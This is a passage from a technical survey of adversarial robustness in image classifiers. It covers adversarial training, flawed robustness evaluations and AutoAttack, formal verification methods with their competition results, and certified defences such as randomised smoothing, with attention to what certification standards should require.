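4. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch, because the network has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

The correction treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst case. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

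Training against a weak attack leaves a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When the team trained networks using the one-step fast gradient sign method with large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to cope with the narrow set of perturbations that this method produces but had no robustness to PGD.

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

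Training against attacks lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the hardened network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD. A conventionally trained network in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* had 0% robust accuracy at the same budget.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training therefore raised the error rate on unmodified images from 4.8% to 12.7%. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed theoretically that such a loss of accuracy is inherent and not just a result of poor training. An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning.

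Suppose a classifier uses one strong clue and 10,000 faint ones to tell apart two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each faint clue is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the label. A single faint clue barely helps, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, a third of the shift, so the average has the same sign as the label about 99.9% of the time.

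An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every faint clue from 0.03 towards the label to 0.03 away from it. The average then points to the wrong class about 99.9% of the time. The same budget cannot turn the strong clue from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. The remaining five percentage points can come only from clues that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues called these clues non-robust features.

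Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the balance adjustable with a training method called TRADES. They split a model's errors under attack into two groups: images that it misreads anyway, and images that it reads correctly until a permitted perturbation changes the answer. TRADES has a separate term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D measures how far the output on the perturbed image differs from the output on the original. Raising β puts more weight on keeping the two outputs alike and less on classifying the original correctly. On CIFAR-10, a TRADES network had 84.92% ordinary accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks used for the RobustBench ranking. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% and 44.04%. The networks also differ in design, so TRADES may not explain the whole difference.

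Extra training data can improve both ordinary and robust accuracy. A 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, trained on additional images, reached 89.69% ordinary and 59.53% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues found the same pattern across the RobustBench models. In the invented example, more data can help a network find other strong clues, but it cannot make the faint ones safer.

Hardened models still have lower ordinary accuracy than conventionally trained ones, though the gap has narrowed. Bunzel compared 184 hardened models with conventional models of the same design, or of a closely related one where nobody had published a figure for the exact design (about half of the cases). On average, the hardened models' ordinary accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The average ordinary accuracy of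 newly published hardened ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best conventional model reached 91.0%.

Average robust accuracy can also hide weak classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely from class to class, and was especially low for the "deer" class under L∞ attacks. If a requirement for traffic signs sets only an overall threshold, a model could meet it and still fail on most stop signs.

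### When the gradient misleads the tester

Papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness, without formal proof, for nine techniques. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked all nine under the threat models that the techniques' developers had chosen. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were adversarial training and a close variant of it.

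A model masks its gradient when the gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. PGD then stalls, and the tester records a high score. Athalye and colleagues found three causes, and each had a remedy:

| What spoils the gradient | Defence | Remedy | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step function | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient | 80% | 30% |
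| Randomness | Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| A very long computation | PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | Use a simple substitute for the cleaning step | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers designed an attack for these rows, trained the network against it, and measured 80% accuracy under it.

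In their own tests, adversarial images computed on a different, ordinary hardened network reduced the accuracy to 67%. An attacker with no access to the model had done better than one with full access. This was a warning sign, because a good full-access attack should do at least as well.

Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if each step were a smooth ramp. This approximation let PGD make progress, and accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only a weak attack.

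The developers of the random resizing defence considered an attack that averaged over many more random draws, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". When the attack was tried, it succeeded on every image.

A tester can look for masked gradients without knowing their cause. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
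- The attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget. An attacker who can change every value by half the full range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so a score well above chance at that budget means that the attack is broken.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

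These checks take little effort, and a test standard could require them. They cannot show that a score is right, because a model may pass all five and still fail against an attack that nobody has tried.

### Thirteen defences, thirteen failures

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. These were almost absent from defence papers in 2017 and appeared in nearly all of them by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they had picked from three leading conferences to represent different ideas. The teams behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply.

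One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks the gradient on purpose. In each layer of the network, only the k largest values pass through, and the rest become zero. The team tested a version that keeps a tenth of the values. When the input changes slightly, different values pass through, and the output jumps. The loss around an image therefore looks like many small plateaus at different heights, and the gradient describes only the plateau that contains the attacker's current input.

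The developers had measured 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that combined this with adversarial training. Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They had also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because separately trained networks can differ greatly internally.

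They began with ordinary PGD at 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the loss close to an image and saw it jump when the input changed by less than 0.1%. So they averaged the gradient over a wider area. At every step, the final attack computed it at 20,000 random points around the current image and moved in the average direction. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy was 0.16%.

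That amounts to two million gradient computations per image, so a laboratory with a fixed limit of a few hundred would have missed it. The averaging was a familiar technique. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools for any of the thirteen defences, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The hard part was working out why the earlier attacks had failed.

Some defences are designed to detect and reject adversarial examples. One relied on the observation that noise changes the network's scores more for an adversarial example than for an ordinary image, and its developers claimed a 71.4% detection rate. But this greater sensitivity to noise was specific to the attacks they had used. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image of another class and optimised the perturbation until the network's scores matched those for that image and stayed stable under noise. The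 detector caught none of the resulting adversarial examples, although it rejected some ordinary images.

Another defence used so much randomness that it misclassified 5–10% of unmodified test inputs on any given try. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model misclassified it. A requirement that covers randomised models therefore has to specify how many tries the attacker gets and whether a single error counts as a failure.

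### AutoAttack

Few laboratories can spend weeks studying each model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a battery that runs without any tuning, which they named AutoAttack. It has four components:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
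2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, the black-box method, with 5,000 queries.

The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it.

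The DLR loss addresses the flaw that had made defensive distillation look robust, in which very large scores reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. For an image that the model still classifies correctly, it is

DLR = −(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

With scores of 10, 7 and 2, the DLR loss is −3/8, or −0.375. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the model's answers nor the loss, which is still −300/800 = −0.375. The second component uses a variant of this formula that includes the target class's score. One published CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy component and 0% under the DLR component. Its developers had reported 31.4%.

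Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 published models that give the same answer every time. For 48 of them, it produced a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The two scores differed by only 0.03 points for the remaining model, whose developers had restarted PGD 180 times. All nine randomised models they tested also scored lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

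The four attacks complement one another. DLR was usually the strongest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Square Attack was the strongest on MNIST. Used alone, every attack except DLR overestimated robust accuracy by at least 59 percentage points on at least one model.

### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a public ranking with conditions of entry. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that satisfy three restrictions:

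- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The same input always produces the same output.
- The model does not run an optimisation procedure of its own while classifying, as some defences do to clean the image.

The restrictions exclude the kinds of defence for which standard attacks are unreliable. Developers also have to publish a paper describing the method and share the trained model, which the organisers then test themselves. An entry can appear temporarily before the model is shared if the developers have run AutoAttack on the model, but the ranking marks the entry as unverified.

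Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the ranking shows the lowest known score next to the AutoAttack score. The software also raises a warning if Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. This automatically checks for the second warning sign of Athalye and colleagues.

The organisers added the warning because of a k-Winners-Take-All model. Its developers had reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced that to 7.40%. AutoAttack showed that the developers' figure was too high, but its own figure was still more than twice the lowest known one.

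A certification scheme could adopt most of these rules, but probably not the restrictions, because a safety authority may have to judge any product a manufacturer submits, including models with a random component, which a ranking can exclude. Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably for products outside the restrictions, so testers would have to design attacks for each case.

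Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence. The two positions are compatible, but they imply different requirements. A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack gives the same result in every competent laboratory, but it may miss a weakness that an adaptive attack is more likely to find. The result of an adaptive attack, however, depends on who designs it. A standard could require both tests and use the lower score.

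AutoAttack remained the reference in September 2026, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) described it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Meanwhile, researchers have found stronger attacks and more defences whose robustness had been overstated. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The review also covers diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove perturbations before classification. This method's apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Even TRADES can mask gradients with some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

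### Scale, people and the scores in 2026

Under AutoAttack, which serves as a common measure, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 59.5% in 2019, 66.6% in 2021 and 71.1% in 2023. The gains came from larger networks, more data and refinements of adversarial training. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far these methods could raise robust accuracy.

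They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, produced by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the results to a formula of the kind that developers of language models use:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants that the team estimated, and β here is unrelated to the β in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but E stays the same. B and E depend on the quality of the images.

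They used the formula to divide computing effort better between network size and data. Their best model, trained on 300 million artificial images, reached 74% robust accuracy. But the formula predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations. These estimates assume the training methods of 2024 and extend the curve about a billionfold beyond the data, so they are weak evidence of what a better method could achieve.

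The team also showed people the images AutoAttack had produced against their best model, and estimated that people, too, would classify only about 90% of them correctly. In the remaining 10% or so, the perturbation had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. One image labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The study was small, and other research suggests that attacks on hardened networks produce images especially likely to fool people. Still, the result undermines the assumption behind the 8/255 budget that no permitted change alters the true label. A requirement of 95% robust accuracy on this test would partly reward a model for answers that people consider wrong.

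In July 2026, Bunzel listed the most robust model in each RobustBench category:

| Test | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best conventional model, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training to make it more robust. The newest model in the ranking also dates from 2024, so the ranking's record had not improved for well over a year, while other areas of AI advanced rapidly. Better models may exist outside the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked model makes about 13 times as many errors on unmodified photographs as the best conventional model, and an attacker can still fool it on about a quarter of all images.

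*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* offers a reason for the remaining weakness. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times to estimate the size of the region of possible images that the network assigns to, say, "cat". For a conventional CIFAR-10 network, the region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real cat photographs vary in only about 20. A region that large comes close to almost every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is likely to make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks assigned vastly more images to a class than a person would.

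### The same threshold, a different verdict

Suppose that in early 2020 a standard had required at least 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without naming an attack. Of the 25 models that Croce and Hein list with this budget, 14 would have passed on their developers' own figures, but only five would have passed under AutoAttack. The model with the highest claimed accuracy would have complied on its developers' figure of 68.7%, but it scored 36.45% under AutoAttack, well below the adversarial training of 2017.

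If one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed, so a requirement has to specify the attack, its settings and the software version. No attack can confirm that a model has "at least 50% robust accuracy", because that claim covers all possible perturbations. A laboratory can check for "at least 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255", but a model that passes can still fail against a better attack the following year.

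Limiting the attacker's computing effort narrows the claim further. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool instead of one has not become more robust. But every laboratory test has to stop at some point, so the certificate should state how much computing effort the test allowed. It should also have an expiry date or a rule for retesting, since a new attack can lower the score of an unchanged model.

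## Proving that no small perturbation works (from 2017)

Verification replaces the attacker's search with a mathematical argument that covers every permitted perturbation at once. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a verifier as a program that takes a classifier, an input and a budget. It can produce three results:

- a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer
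- a counterexample, meaning a permitted perturbation that does change the answer
- "unknown", because its estimates were too rough or its time ran out

A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster but may return "unknown" no matter how long it runs.

A proof shows that the classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a classifier reads a 50 km/h sign as 80, a verifier may prove that it will do so under every small perturbation. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images whose classification is both correct and proven stable, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

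The "unknown" results can be numerous enough to affect a comparison. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for two CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified 66.04% of the test images for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For the wider network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. A requirement based on proofs needs a rule for images on which the verifier runs out of time, and the cautious rule is to count them as failures.

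### Checking every linear case

Many networks pass each hidden value z through a ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is "on" in one case and "off" in the other. Once it is clear which units are on, the rest of the network is linear and easy to analyse. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

margin = h₁ − h₂ − 0.4

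The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, so the answer is right when the margin is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0, h₂ is 0.2 and the margin is 0.4.

Let the attacker change each input by up to 0.15. Then x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so the unit h₁ is always on. But x₁ − x₂ can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5, which leaves two cases:

- If h₂ is on, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 = 2x₂ − 0.4. Since x₂ is at least 0.25, the margin is at least 0.1.
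- If h₂ is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.3.

The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units can give about a million cases and 300 can give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Larger perturbation budgets leave more units undecided, which increases the number of cases.

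Katz and colleagues' own verifier, Reluplex, postpones splitting units into their on and off cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and at first lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit only if repeated repairs do not fix its violation.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Aviation particularly needs such evidence. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, summarise the European rules as requiring systems to work safely under all foreseeable conditions. Developers currently also trace every line of code back to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a trained network's weights. The original checks on ACAS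 Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same case analysis to a general-purpose solver. For a unit with input z between l (negative) and u (positive), the developer adds a switch a that can only be 0 or 1, and four conditions on the output h:

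h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u · a,  h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

These conditions force h to equal z when a = 1, and force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0 when a = 0. The solver then searches for the lowest margin over all inputs and switch settings. Tight values of l and u reduce the computation, because a unit whose input cannot change sign needs no switch. Using such bounds, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within an L∞ budget of 0.1 for one MNIST digit classifier. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none, so the upper and lower bounds on that network's robustness coincided.

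The time a proof takes also depends on how the network computes its function. ReluSplitter, a tool for making harder tests for verifiers, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided units. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different certified accuracies under the same time limit.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation avoids the cases altogether by tracking only the lowest and highest value of every number in the network. If the inputs of a layer with weights W and biases b have centre c and half-width r, its outputs have

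centre = W · c + b,  half-width = |W| · r

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. A ReLU is then applied to the two ends of each range. The calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. For the small network above, it gives:

| Quantity | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
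| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| margin | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.9 |

The lowest margin combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. With a budget of 0.05, this margin is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the network is robust at this input. With a budget of 0.15, it is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the result is "unknown".

The case analysis showed that the network is robust at 0.15. The interval method fails to prove this because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the largest h₂, which requires a high x₁, and x₁ cannot be both. In a deep network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer, so the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything unless training has kept them narrow.

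### Linear bounds with branch and bound

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. In the example with a budget of 0.15, the input of h₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. The line joining the ReLU's values at these two ends lies on or above the ReLU everywhere in between:

h₂ ≤ (5/6) · (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1)

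Putting this into the margin gives

margin ≥ (1/6) · x₁ + (11/6) · x₂ − 0.483

Most of x₁ has cancelled out. The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05, at x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.25. This proves robustness at the budget where intervals failed, although the bound is below the true minimum of 0.1.

With a budget of 0.18, the same calculation gives −0.04 and the result is "unknown" again. Branch and bound then splits the undecided unit, h₂. If h₂ is on, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.04. If h₂ is off, the margin is at least 0.24. Both bounds are positive, so the proof succeeds. In a large network, the verifier splits one unit, recomputes the bounds for both cases, discards any case with a positive bound, and splits the others further. It stops early if it finds a counterexample. With a budget of 0.25, for instance, the input (0.6, 0.15) is permitted and has a margin of −0.1.

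The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. If a unit enters the margin with a positive sign, the verifier bounds the ReLU from below with a line through the origin, whose slope can be anything from 0 to 1. The α part adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. The β part adds the conditions from each split to the bounds. Much of the method's speed comes from running many cases in parallel on graphics processors. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

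### What verifiers could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and the organisers ran them all on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong result lost 150. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, which ranged in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The rules limited the combined time for each benchmark to six hours, but two exceeded the limit.

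α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong results. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
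|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 result, which sounds the most impressive, covers only 18 problems, and some of them allowed the attacker to change just one pixel. Architecture can affect how hard a network is to verify more than size does. The winner left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved, even though the transformers have only two or three layers and their developers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The traffic-sign networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to save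 memory and energy. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 traffic-sign problems, even at the smallest budget.

An attack can miss many counterexamples. In one benchmark, the designers hid counterexamples in synthetic networks so that PGD would have trouble finding them. A deliberately simple entry that searched with PGD found none in 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Ordinary networks are not designed to hide counterexamples, so the result does not measure how often PGD fails in practice.

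Verifiers have bugs. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one result and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, for 94. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually have no independent way to check a proof. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would probably have got the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. A long-term goal of theirs is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

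### Certificates from the classifier itself

Some classifiers come with a guarantee that needs no separate verifier. One approach limits how fast the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K · d. For L2 distances, Brau and colleagues give this certified radius, within which the answer cannot change:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · K)

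If K is 1 and the two highest scores are 3 and 2, the radius is 0.71. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

Keeping K small is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but 20 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a K of about 3,300, which shrinks the radius in the example to 0.0002. Developers therefore design every layer to have a constant of 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) did this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, and trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

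Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed into a practical method, works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose there are two classes and the more frequent one has a probability of at least p, which is above one half. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within an L2 radius of

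R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The formula also holds for more than two classes if all classes other than the predicted one are treated as a single class.

The formula's worst case is a straight boundary between the classes, perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. If noise carries the image across that boundary 10% of the time, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.64. Moving the image 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the majority from 90% to about 75%, and moving it 0.64 produces a tie. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other boundary is worse, and that no larger radius follows from p and σ alone.

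Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely answer and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is below one half, the method abstains. Because p is estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still fail on a perturbation within the radius.

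The certified L2 radius of 0.64 also falls far short of covering an L∞ budget of 8/255. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker with that budget can change each of the 150,528 colour values by 0.0314, which moves the image an L2 distance of √150,528 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2, about 19 times the certified radius. Dividing the radius by √150,528 ≈ 388 gives the L∞ budget that the certificate does cover, about 0.00165, which is less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this kind of conversion with the best certified L∞ results for smoothing.

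More samples would not close the gap. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, the radius for σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9. A radius of 12.2 would require the classifier to misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹³⁰. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

### Certified accuracy beside its budget

Developers can also train a network to be easy to verify. Certified training resembles adversarial training, but it replaces the attack with interval bounds. A PGD attack underestimates the worst loss within the budget, while interval bounds overestimate it, so lowering this overestimate moves the network towards provable robustness. Training with interval bounds alone greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, so the leading methods combine them with attacks.

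The table gives recent certified accuracies. The L∞ results come from Ladner and colleagues, the Lipschitz network results from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which combines random noise with layers of limited Lipschitz constant.

| Data | Budget | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
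|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | Certified training | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Certified training | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | Certified training | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
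| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.75 | Plain smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 75.3% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.75 | Smoothing with limited layers, σ = 0.25 | 85.4% | 44.3% |

A budget of 36/255 in L2 is far smaller than 8/255 in L∞. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step, and on a 224-by-224 photograph by less than a tenth of a step. A claim of "81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255" would mislead a buyer who did not ask which norm it used.

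At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in L∞, the certified accuracy of 35.49% is less than half the 75.28% that the best RobustBench model reaches under attack. The gap reflects accuracy lost in exchange for provable robustness, since the certified network also misclassifies 43% of unmodified images. Because the two networks are different, the gap does not measure how many undiscovered adversarial examples the RobustBench model has.

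Progress has been slow at a budget of 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned old and new methods with the same automated procedure and the same number of trials. At 8/255, all of them performed about equally well, including the original interval method from 2018. At 2/255, the newer methods performed better than the older ones, and retuning improved them beyond what their developers had achieved.

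Their study also gives reason to doubt many published scores. Researchers commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse. A proof for an individual image remains valid, but the certified share overstates how well the network will do on new images. A standard should therefore keep the test images from the developer, as it would for an attack-based test.

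### Estimating how often random perturbations fail

If a network is too large for a proof, a tester can ask what share of all permitted perturbations cause an error. Since simple random sampling misses very rare failures, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. In a simplified version with 1,000 samples:

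1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations within the budget and compute the classifier's margin for each.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the first level, and about a tenth of all perturbations lie below it.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and shift each copy at random, rejecting any shift that takes it back above the level.
4. Set a new level in the same way and repeat until the margin reaches zero, where the classifier starts to fail.

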